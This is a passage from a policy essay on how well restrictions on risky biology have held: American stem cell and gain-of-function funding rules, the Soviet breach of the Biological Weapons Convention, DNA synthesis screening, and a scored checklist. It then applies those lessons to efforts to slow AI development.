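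The rule cannot explain much of the 2001 figure, because Bush announced it in August and Furman and colleagues assume that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. They attribute the early drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration froze applications that NIH had already invited. When they compared embryonic stem cell research with other stem cell research, only the shortfall of 2002 and 2003 stood out. They consider that a poor comparison because many laboratories worked on both, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact percentages. It is easier to trust the broader pattern of a sharp loss for two or three years, followed by a recovery led by the institutions with the most money and the best connections.

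### The 2014 pause on virus research

*U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* (Steenhuysen, 2017) recounts that the laboratory accidents of 2014 involved anthrax as well as bird flu. On 17 October 2014, the government stopped new funding for some "gain-of-function" research. According to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, the pause applied to any project that "could be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza viruses or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between mammals through the air.

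The pause stopped 21 publicly funded projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Agencies could make exceptions for work urgently needed for public health or national security, and they exempted ten of the 21 over the next three years. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that Francis Collins, then NIH's director, thought the other 11 were "probably obsolete" by the end. His remark suggests that a three-year pause can end a project that depends on grants, even if the funder never intends to ban it.

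This moratorium was to last until the government had weighed the risks and benefits and adopted a system of review, which it did in December 2017. According to BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017), an independent panel would now assess any proposal to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", roughly a germ altered by researchers and likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent.

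### Few projects reached the panel

By early 2023 the panel had reviewed only three or four projects. Few scientists may have wanted to do such work, or someone may have decided earlier in the process that a project did not qualify for review. The panel saw only projects that a funding agency, usually the NIH institute for infectious diseases, had already judged worth funding and chose to send it. The framework also excluded altered viruses that came from disease surveillance or vaccine production.

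The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the process in January 2023 and found that the health department had never set a standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so each agency had to interpret the phrase itself. Two virologists could honestly disagree about whether the same experiment was reasonably anticipated to produce something dangerous.

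The dispute over research in Wuhan was also about this wording. In 2014 NIH gave a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit in New York that studied bat coronaviruses, and EcoHealth passed about $600,000 of it to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 NIH staff asked whether some of this work fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued that it did not, because nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect people. It offered to stop and report if an altered virus grew much better than the original, and NIH agreed on that condition.

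In 2021 Anthony Fauci, who ran NIH's infectious diseases institute, told the Senate that NIH had never funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Senator Rand Paul accused him of lying. Fauci was using the official definition of the term, while Paul was using its ordinary sense. That October NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report a result promptly, as its grant required, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH also said the viruses involved were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have been its source. In 2024 NIH's deputy director told a House committee that whether NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan depended on the definition, and that in the generic sense it had.

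In January 2023, another audit, by the health department's inspector general, found that NIH had identified possible risks in EcoHealth's work but had not monitored it effectively. One of EcoHealth's progress reports was almost two years late. NIH had not sent the research to the outside panel because it had concluded that the definition did not apply. The government barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years, but only in January 2025. The argument over the definition continues, although the rules that contained it are no longer in force. Fauci appeared before a Senate committee again on 29 July 2026, and *Fauci Hearing Brings Renewed Scrutiny to Risky Gain-of-Function Research* (Zdan, 2026) covered the hearing.

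In October 2022, Boston University researchers reported making a hybrid coronavirus, and NIH officials said they had not known about the experiment. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself, using federal money only to develop some of the tools, and that the work was not gain-of-function research. Its reply relied on two limits of the funding rule, who paid for the work and what counted as gain-of-function research, and the university had decided both questions without asking NIH. It did have approval from its own safety committee and from the city's health commission, whose authority did not depend on grants.

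### A policy replaced before anyone could use it

In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, to take effect a year later. COGR, an association of American research universities, found that it "vastly expands" the range of germs and experiments that need review and places heavy new burdens on researchers and safety committees. Scientists and their institutions would make the first assessment.

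On 5 May 2025, one day before that policy took effect, President Donald Trump signed an order to replace it within 120 days and suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Agencies suspended 40 projects that year. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese feature on the dispute. Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Officials also halted some antibody research not directly connected with altering a germ.

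The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, where earlier policies had required extra review. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director called this the first explicit prohibition. The policy also bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms, a firmer rule than most earlier statements on mirror life from scientists and funders.

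NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the projects flagged in 2025 on hold until the agency had written its own detailed rules. The holds were meant to be temporary, but by September they had lasted more than a year. One passage of the policy gives agencies until mid-November to issue guidance, while another gives them until January 2027.

### What the new definition leaves open

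The 2026 policy drops the list of named germs that earlier rules relied on. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the replacement as "a risk-based approach centered on the potential consequences of research". The policy prohibits a project if it aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a germ easier to spread or harder to treat, and is also capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences".

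Much ordinary work on infectious disease could meet the first test, so whether an experiment is banned depends mostly on the second, which concerns its consequences. These include a surge in hospital admissions, trade losses, and damage to tourism, hunting or fishing. According to a footnote, researchers should weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. Scientists could therefore agree on all the technical facts about an experiment and still disagree about whether the government has banned it.

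Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, said in the feature on Huxiu that the policy could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down such broad categories of work would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

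The applicant still makes the first decision. Before asking for money, the lead scientist has to state in writing whether the project meets the definition, and an official at the university certifies the application. If they report a possible problem, an independent body reviews the project and recommends whether to fund it. If they report none, the funding agency checks the statement, and the independent body may audit up to 25% of such statements each year, though the policy sets no minimum.

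The penalties are much heavier than those Martin Cline faced in the 1980s. A scientist or university that breaks the policy can lose its current grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Grant recipients must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That term comes from the False Claims Act, a fraud law that lets private whistleblowers sue and keep part of what the government recovers. Colleagues who heard about Cline's and He Jiankui's plans had little reason to report them, but an American laboratory worker in that position might now have a financial reason to do so.

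Heavy penalties and a vague definition can also make careful people give up permitted work. A university with hundreds of millions of dollars in grants may drop a useful tuberculosis project rather than defend its reading of "societal consequences" to an auditor. A reckless applicant can exploit the same vagueness by claiming to have read the definition differently.

### Why the two restrictions failed in different places

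Both restrictions bound people who held federal grants, but scientists responded to them differently. The 2001 rule was clear about which stem cell lines it excluded, so scientists who wanted those lines looked for other money. They found it because patients' groups, wealthy donors and state voters hoped for cures. Virologists probably had fewer other sources of money, because their work needs expensive secure laboratories and few donors want to be associated with making flu more contagious. They could gain more by arguing that their projects fell outside the definition of restricted research, and the agency judging that argument often wanted to fund them.

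Each restriction had a feature that would have been useful in the other. A list of approved materials, like NIH's list of stem cell lines, would have left EcoHealth less room to argue, although it would also have missed any germ the drafters had not thought of. The 2026 policy covers more privately funded research than Bush's rule did. A university that receives federal life sciences funding has to look for dangerous research funded from other sources and report it every year, so Boston University could no longer leave such a project unreported because it had paid for the work itself.

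An institution without federal money does not have even that duty. The government "strongly" encourages it to follow the rules anyway and warns that failing to do so may count against it if it applies for a grant. The government acknowledges in the policy that stopping all such research by American organisations would require further legislation. The policy also does not restrict purely computational work unless it involves a foreign country or institution on the government's list of concerns. A company may otherwise use software to design a dangerous organism, provided nobody makes it with federal money. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor how AI changes this kind of work.

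### What funding rules do well

Despite these gaps, a funding rule can be imposed much faster than a law. Bush needed only an announcement, and the government imposed the 2014 pause within months of the accidents that prompted it. Congress has still not managed to ban human cloning. A funder can also restrict a single activity. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that in October 2026 NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases but barred it from hunting for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers complained that the ban conflicted with the network's purpose, but they had to accept it to get the money.

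Conditions on public funding change what most academic laboratories work on. American stem cell research fell far behind for several years, even though scientists could legally have continued with other money, and universities outside the top group had not caught up six years later. That is a substantial effect if a restriction is meant to slow a field down while people work out what to do about it. A slowdown helps much less if one well-funded laboratory can cause the harm, because the institutions with the most talent and money recovered fastest from the stem cell rule.

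Funding rules can also be removed as quickly as they are made. Obama undid the stem cell rule by executive order, and the 2026 policy replaced four earlier policies on risky biological research, the oldest from 2012. A university that builds a review system around one president's definition may have to rebuild it for the next, and a scientist who dislikes the current rule has some reason to wait for an election.

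## Detecting secret breaches: the Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union committed the largest known breach of a restriction in biology. It began expanding its secret biological weapons programme at about the time it signed a treaty forbidding such programmes. No outsider had the right to demand Soviet records, whereas an American agency that funds research can demand a university's.

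### What the treaty forbids

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' guide *Biological Weapons Convention*. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of biological weapons. Under the convention, governments also promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire them, and to destroy or convert any they have.

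The convention bans any biological agent or toxin in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". An exemption for peaceful purposes was unavoidable, because vaccine makers have to grow dangerous germs and armies have to test their masks. But it makes legality depend on purpose, so the same equipment can be legal in one building and illegal in the next. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ production plant and a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials called both projects defensive, but some arms control specialists thought they broke the treaty.

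The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections or create an organisation to carry them out. A government that suspected another of a breach could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### Why Moscow expanded its programme

The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons since the late 1920s. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that Soviet leaders decided between 1969 and 1971 to build a far larger programme based on genetic engineering. They had therefore probably already made that decision when they signed the convention.

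The Soviets had military reasons for their programme. The general staff believed that the United States was ahead in most of the important weapons, and Soviet troops had fought Chinese forces on the border in 1969. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons that November, and the United States destroyed its stocks in front of journalists. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories being converted to cancer research, but he complained that the visit was superficial.

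Scientists in the Soviet programme later recalled compulsory KGB briefings at which officers told them the Americans were still developing germ weapons. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials knew this was false but did not necessarily tell the people below them. The lack of inspections hid the Soviet breach, and it also left any Soviet official who doubted the briefings without independent evidence that the Americans had stopped.

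Ambition mattered too. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind and saw the army as the way to fund it. In a quotation that may be apocryphal, he said that party leaders would not pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Former weapons scientists mostly agreed that he had been the programme's most influential champion, though several thought he had no personal interest in weapons.

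### Biopreparat

Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a civilian organisation founded in 1973 or 1974. Alibek, who was its first deputy chief, describes it in his memoir *Biohazard* as the state pharmaceutical agency, with more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. This cover story was partly true, since the Federation of American Scientists reports in *Biological Weapons* that about half the staff worked on cures and antidotes.

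Estimates of the programme's size vary widely. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reproduces Alibek's count of about 70,000 people working on biological weapons in several state bodies. Some 40,000 of them were at Biopreparat, including about 9,000 scientists and engineers. The Federation of American Scientists gives a total of 25,000 to 32,000. The estimates may differ partly because the sources counted guards, technicians and people who actually made medicines differently. Even the lower figure would make it the largest such programme in the world.

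### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, which was believable because anthrax occurs in livestock. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city, and the US government asked the Soviet government about it in March 1980. Soviet officials kept to their explanation for more than a decade, and some Western scientists thought it might be true.

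The KGB had confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden notes and tissue samples. These showed that victims had breathed in the bacteria, which does not happen when people eat bad meat. In 1992 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier found the official account plausible, took a team to the city. They interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been in early April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the military laboratory. The team published its findings in 1994, fifteen years after the accident.

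### Defectors, visits and a confession

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. The two governments raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites.

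With months to prepare, the hosts had removed equipment and rehearsed explanations about vaccines. The visitors left convinced that the programme was offensive, but they had no proof. Alibek, who had helped organise the deception, joined a return visit to American sites that December. He saw no sign there of the weapons programme the KGB had described, and he defected in 1992.

Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, ordered the programme to stop in 1992 and publicly admitted that it had violated the convention. In September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites. Over the next two years, Western teams visited several civilian plants in Russia, and Russian teams visited British and American ones, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer. Russia never opened its military laboratories, and the visits had stopped by the mid-1990s. Under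 Vladimir Putin, senior officials went back to describing the Soviet programme as purely defensive.

### How long the secret lasted

Zilinskas says the breach lasted more than 20 years, though the convention was in force for only the last 17. For the first 14 of those 17 years, until Pasechnik defected, Western governments had suspicions about Sverdlovsk but no senior insider to explain what was happening.

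A secret can survive for years even when thousands of people share it. If Biopreparat employed on average only half its peak number of scientists and engineers, they worked some 63,000 person-years in the 14 years before the first defector emerged. The Soviet Union was unusually good at keeping such secrets because few of its scientists could travel, the KGB watched them, and even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about top-level decisions. A country where scientists could change jobs and move abroad would probably have lost the secret sooner.

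No single kind of evidence was enough. The Sverdlovsk outbreak had a possible innocent explanation, and Pasechnik was only one witness. From his account, the 1991 visitors knew where to look, and what they saw made it more credible. Yeltsin's admission settled the main question, but Moscow has never released the documents, so historians still depend largely on interviews and memoirs. Journalists played a smaller part in exposing the programme than they did in exposing He Jiankui.

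UN inspectors, who had sweeping powers in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, uncovered its biological weapons programme partly through its purchases. They found that Iraq had imported far more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted to an offensive programme, but it did not admit to filling weapons with biological agents until after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August.

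### Why there is still no inspection protocol

From 1995 to 2001, negotiators worked on a protocol to the convention that would have required governments to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits and investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspectors would not catch a determined cheat, since a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant, and that visits could expose defensive research and companies' trade secrets. Without American support, the talks collapsed.

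The 1991 visits give some support to the first argument, because the experts found no proof even with a defector's help. But they left more suspicious, and in the early 1980s even suspicion would have given other governments stronger grounds to press Moscow. The protocol's supporters thought it would make cheating harder and more expensive, though they never claimed it would catch everyone. The worry about trade secrets was more practical, since drug companies could lose a lot through a careless inspector and had nothing obvious to gain.

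In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen it. The group's seven topics include compliance and verification. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva, reports that the group works by consensus, so one objection can block a text. Iran and Russia have objected in recent sessions. In August 2026 the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. Delegates had agreed on about 90% of the draft report by then, but they can withdraw their agreement if the whole report fails.

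Even a complete report would not create inspectors, because its text on verification deals with what future discussions might cover. CBW Events (2026) reported that delegates had settled almost all of that text by the end of the August session. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) noted that this left five negotiating days before the group had to finish its recommendations for a 2027 review conference. On 7 December, the first of those days, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the delegates that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

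### Countries that gave up the weapons

Most countries appear to have complied with the convention without inspectors. Britain had abandoned its offensive programme in the 1950s, and the United States has made public many of the records of how its large programme ended. According to CBW Events, the convention played a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared.

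The usual alternative explanation is that the weapons were not worth having. Germs act slowly, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and they may infect the attacker's own troops. Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter that the United States would never use germ weapons and could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. A ban also suited a nuclear power because it discouraged poorer countries from acquiring a cheap alternative to nuclear weapons.

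Low military value probably explains much of the other countries' restraint, but the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and expanded its biological programme anyway, partly because a biochemist wanted money for his field and the generals feared falling behind. A weapon of little use to a country can still be very useful to the people who get budgets for developing it. The other countries' compliance is also partly a guess, because nobody can inspect them. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) note in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American intelligence agencies now assert that active offensive programmes exist.

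### Checking orders for DNA

When inspectors cannot visit every laboratory, governments can monitor supplies that the forbidden work needs. Some proposals for AI would track advanced chips. In biology, the best candidate is synthetic DNA, which specialised companies make to order from a sequence the customer sends. The Institute for Progress argues in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* that almost every way of engineering a pandemic germ requires synthetic DNA or RNA, and that a few suppliers and countries dominate the more complex work.

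To screen an order, the supplier uses software to compare the sequence with those of dangerous germs and toxins, and checks that the customer is a real laboratory with a legitimate reason to want it. If there is a match, staff examine the order and may refuse it or tell the authorities.

Companies began screening orders for synthetic DNA themselves. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that after scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, private groups developed the first screening software, and the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. By then, leading suppliers had formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, published in The Scientist, one supplier called the arrangement useful but "largely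 an honor system" and asked for national standards.

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced its screening rules with a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal life sciences funding will have to buy any synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use screening software that a federal standards agency has tested, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Buyers who break the rules face penalties much like those in the July policy on dangerous virus research.

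Elsewhere, most screening rules are still voluntary or only proposed:

| Place | Measure | Position in late 2026 | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal purchasing policy | Issued in November; full force in October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding |
| United States | Two bipartisan bills in Congress | Pending | Would extend screening to the private market |
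| California | Statute on DNA purchases | In force | Public universities |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | Adoption expected in 2027 | All suppliers in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of 2024 | Published | Nobody; it is voluntary |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Stalled over its provisions on modified organisms | Would cover suppliers |
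| China and India | No national screening policy | None | Nobody, though large Chinese suppliers have joined the consortium |

### Where screening is incomplete

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers, or about one in ten, have screening that outsiders can identify. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist, had earlier estimated that consortium members hold about 80% of the market. These figures can both be true, because the largest companies are the most likely to screen. But market share overstates security, because ordinary customers choose a supplier by price and speed, whereas someone with bad intentions would have a reason to look for one that does not screen.

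Zakaria and colleagues found that governments in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America have not asked suppliers outside the consortium to screen orders, and that cost also deters suppliers from screening. A supplier that screens has to pay staff to examine orders and may lose impatient customers to a competitor that doesn't. Major American suppliers have therefore endorsed a law covering the whole market. They have a commercial interest in making rivals bear the same costs, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that badly designed rules could entrench the largest firms.

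The American policy also leaves out private buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about a quarter of the country's research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A national law would cover private buyers and could also increase screening abroad, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep selling to American buyers, who account for 30% to 40% of the world market. Mehta and Hopkins think such a law might reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders worldwide.

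Benchtop machines that make DNA are a newer difficulty, since laboratories that own one don't need to order DNA from anyone. The November policy requires federally funded buyers to choose machines that run only jobs authorised by approved screening software.

Screening is mainly a defence against individuals and small groups. A government with its own factories and chemists could make the DNA itself, or order a state-owned supplier to fill its orders without screening them, and Biopreparat had the resources for either.

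## A checklist from the biology record, and how AI differs

Similar explanations for success and failure recur across the biology cases, and they suggest six conditions that a drafter can check before a restriction takes effect.

### The six conditions

Each condition scores 2 if the restriction clearly meets it, 0 if it clearly does not, and 1 for anything in between.

| Condition | Scores 2 if | Scores 0 if | Cases that suggested it |
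|---|---|---|---|
| A checkable line | A record or an object settles whether someone has crossed it | People have to judge purposes or likely consequences | 14-day rule; American virus rules |
| Little to gain by crossing it | Hardly anyone would want to | Money, fame or military advantage awaits whoever does | Cloning; germline editing |
| Few able actors | A handful of teams could do it | Hundreds could | The pauses of 1974 and 2012; germline editing |
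| A body with a hold over them | Someone can stop every able actor, through a licence, a law or money | Nobody can | 14-day rule; companies outside the NIH guidelines |
| Breaches that come to light | Routine records or inspections would reveal one | One could stay hidden for years | Soviet weapons programme |
| A lawful route for related work | Researchers can pursue most of their aims legally | The restriction blocks the useful work too | Mirror molecules; the insulin race |

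Gain includes fame and access to treatment as well as money. The scores also go out of date, because as a method spreads, the same restriction may go from covering three capable laboratories to covering three hundred.

### Scoring the cases

A high score in this table always favours the restriction, so a 2 under "Little gain" means few people had a reason to break it.

| Restriction | Checkable line | Little gain | Few actors | Hold | Exposure | Lawful route | Total | Outcome |
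|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British 14-day embryo limit, since 2016 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 | Kept |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 | Kept |
| Call not to build mirror bacteria | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 | Not yet tested |
| Bans on reproductive cloning | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | Kept, as far as anyone knows |
| Bird flu pause, 2012–13 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | Kept until its signers ended it |
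| NIH gene-splicing guidelines, 1976–80 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | Evaded at least twice; later loosened |
| American stem cell funding rule, 2001–09 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 | Kept for federal grants; work moved to other money |
| Consensus against germline editing, 2015–18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Evaded |
| American virus funding rules, 2014–25 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Eroded by narrow readings |
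| Biological Weapons Convention in the Soviet Union, 1975–92 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | Evaded |

The gene-splicing guidelines are a useful example because they score in the middle. They get 2 for a checkable line, since NIH either had or had not certified a plasmid. They get 0 for gain, because the laboratory that first cloned the insulin gene could expect a patent as well as credit. Few able actors gets 1, because dozens of laboratories could do the work, though not hundreds. The hold also gets 1, because NIH could cut off a university's grants but had no power over a privately funded company. Exposure gets 1 because the San Francisco breach came out only months later, when a reporter telephoned. The lawful route gets 2, since the same team soon cloned the gene again with an approved plasmid. Someone who gave more weight to the slowness of NIH's committee could fairly score the lawful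 route 1, lowering the total from 7 to 6.

### How far to trust the scores

The scores are the author's judgement, and another reader of the same history would change some of them. The author also chose the conditions after seeing how the cases turned out, so it is unsurprising that the four restrictions people kept scored 8 or more and the five they evaded, eroded or worked around scored 7 or less. One extra point for the gene-splicing guidelines would close the gap between the two groups. The totals also weight all six conditions equally, which nothing in the record supports.

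The table's ten cases are too few to separate causes that occur together. Six conditions with three possible scores each allow 729 combinations. In the pauses of 1974 and 2012, for example, few teams were able to do the research, but both pauses were also short, and the checklist has no condition for length. Either or both of these features could explain why scientists complied.

Some conditions fit the outcomes better than others. All four restrictions that people kept scored at least 1 for little gain, while four of the other five scored 0. Three of the kept restrictions also scored 2 for few able actors, and none of the other five did. The lawful route made no visible difference. It scored 2 even in the Soviet Union, where the permitted work on vaccines provided cover for the weapons programme. It is plausible that people who can reach most of their aims legally have less reason to cheat,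 which is the argument for keeping the lawful route in the checklist, but this table offers little support for it.

### Gene drives

A fairer test of the checklist uses cases that played no part in choosing its conditions, such as the campaign for a moratorium on gene drives. An ordinary gene carried by one parent reaches about half the offspring, whereas a gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome and so reaches nearly all of them. A perfect drive that did not harm its carriers could spread from 1% of a randomly mating population to more than 70% in seven generations. Researchers hope to use drives against malaria mosquitoes and invasive pests, but a drive could be very difficult to recall once released.

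The campaign centred on the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, which nearly every country except the United States has joined. The members set up an expert group on synthetic biology in 2014, and a report the next year pointed to "potential undesired consequences" from gene drives, according to Legal Planet's *No restrictive language on gene drives* (2018). In 2016 campaigners asked for a moratorium. The members agreed only that their earlier request for precaution "can also apply" to some organisms with gene drives, as worded on the *Synthetic biology* page of InforMEA, a UN treaty portal.

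Their 2018 decision, also on InforMEA, went further. It urges governments to take a precautionary approach and to consider a release only after a case-by-case risk assessment. It also asks them to seek the consent of affected indigenous peoples and local communities "where appropriate". Campaigners did not get their moratorium but still hailed the decision as a landmark, according to Intellectual Property Watch (2018). Legal Planet's title gives the opposite reading. Both readings are possible because the decision sets conditions on releases but does not forbid any, much like the 2015 statement on germline editing.

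The dispute moved in October 2025 to the IUCN, a conservation union of more than 1,500 governments and organisations. A motion there, published as IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), opposed releasing modified wild organisms that can reproduce in nature. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025), Minderoo, an Australian member opposed to a moratorium, objected that the motion contradicted the UN decision of 2018, which campaigners had celebrated. Members approved five amendments and then narrowly rejected the amended motion, by one vote according to Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology*.

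The day before, members had adopted a policy of judging each use of synthetic biology on its merits. Truthdig reports that it won 88% of the vote. IUCN (2025) says the policy should not be read as supporting or opposing the technology. Its drafters had started from 80 recommendations by a 15-member citizens' assembly and received more than 800 comments. This long search for common ground produced a policy with broad support, but the policy sets a procedure for judging uses rather than banning them.

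If national regulators had enforced the 2025 motion, it would have scored about 8, because a release is easy to define, contained laboratory work would have stayed legal, and the rewards are mostly in public health. That score suggests a fair chance of holding, but the motion never took effect, so it doesn't test the checklist. It does show that the checklist can help a drafter judge whether people would obey a restriction, but not whether anyone will adopt it. No one had released an engineered gene drive into the wild by the time of the vote, even without a moratorium, but national permit rules and unfinished technology are enough to explain that.

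### Animal-to-human transplants

Human donors supply far fewer organs than patients need, and surgeons have long hoped that pigs could make up the difference. But pig DNA contains dormant viruses, and in 1997 researchers in London found that some could infect human cells in a dish. A patient with a pig kidney might then infect relatives and strangers who had never agreed to the risk. In 1998 Fritz Bach, a transplant researcher at Harvard, and several colleagues called for an American moratorium on such transplants until the public had debated the question. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly asked for a binding moratorium in 1999.

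The American proposal would have scored about 9. It would have lost two points on gain, because a working pig organ would be worth billions of dollars, and one on able actors, because any transplant hospital could attempt the surgery. It would have done well on everything else, because an operation would be a clear breach, hospitals keep records, the FDA can refuse permission, and scientists could go on practising on animals.

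The United States never adopted a general moratorium. The FDA halted trials of pig tissue in October 1997 but let them resume over the following months as companies developed tests for the virus. A 1999 study found no infection in 160 patients exposed to living pig tissue. Companies then cut back, largely because recipients' immune systems destroyed the organs, so the lull that followed is little evidence that they were obeying restrictions. In January 2022 surgeons in Maryland gave a dying man, David Bennett, a heart from a gene-edited pig, with emergency permission from the FDA. He lived for two months. The heart carried a different pig virus that screening had missed, though nobody is known to have caught it from him. The FDA cleared formal trials of pig kidneys in 2025.

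The score correctly predicted that American surgeons would wait for permission, but not that the regulator would grant it once the organs began to work. The total of 9 doesn't show why. When the rewards are high and the regulator is strong, people focus on persuading the regulator, as British embryologists are now doing over the 14-day limit. When the regulator has no power across the border, some go elsewhere. From 2000, while other countries hesitated, doctors in Mexico City gave pig pancreas cells to twelve diabetic adolescents. A drafter should therefore read the scores for gain and hold together, because they suggest whether people will try to get a restriction loosened or go elsewhere to avoid it.

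### What scholars of restraint have concluded

Matthijs Maas thinks people are too pessimistic about restraint, and argues in an essay on Verfassungsblog that the record is imperfect but better than rational self-interest would predict. Some of his examples involve fear of the consequences. Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built, and three governments gave up radiological weapons. Others have little to do with danger. Bureaucratic infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons and the early Soviet missile force, and electric cars lost an equal share of the American market in the early 1900s partly because drivers thought petrol cars more masculine.

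A restriction can't reproduce infighting or fashion, so these cases help a drafter less than their number suggests. Maas suggests one practical measure missing from the checklist, which is to steer hardware investment towards a different kind of technology. Early work on neural networks may have been delayed by decades because funding and hardware went to a rival approach. He also warns that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past, including a single institution in charge and strong public aversion.

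Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, makes a similar case using technologies that people were slow to pursue despite their value. From the 1970s to the 2000s, the FDA barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939. Grace also cites the Asilomar moratorium and the guidelines that followed, and concludes that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought". Stigma can also coordinate people who have no formal agreement.

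The medical examples depend on a regulator that can refuse a licence, but American AI developers need no licence to train a model. Grace's example of human genetic modification is out of date. In 2022 it was fair to describe it as valuable but barely pursued anywhere, yet by 2025 companies were raising money for it. A more interesting argument is that developers have no economic incentive to build a system that would probably destroy them along with everyone else. That is correct, but only for developers who believe the system is that dangerous. A developer who expects its own version to be safe still expects to gain enormously from building it.

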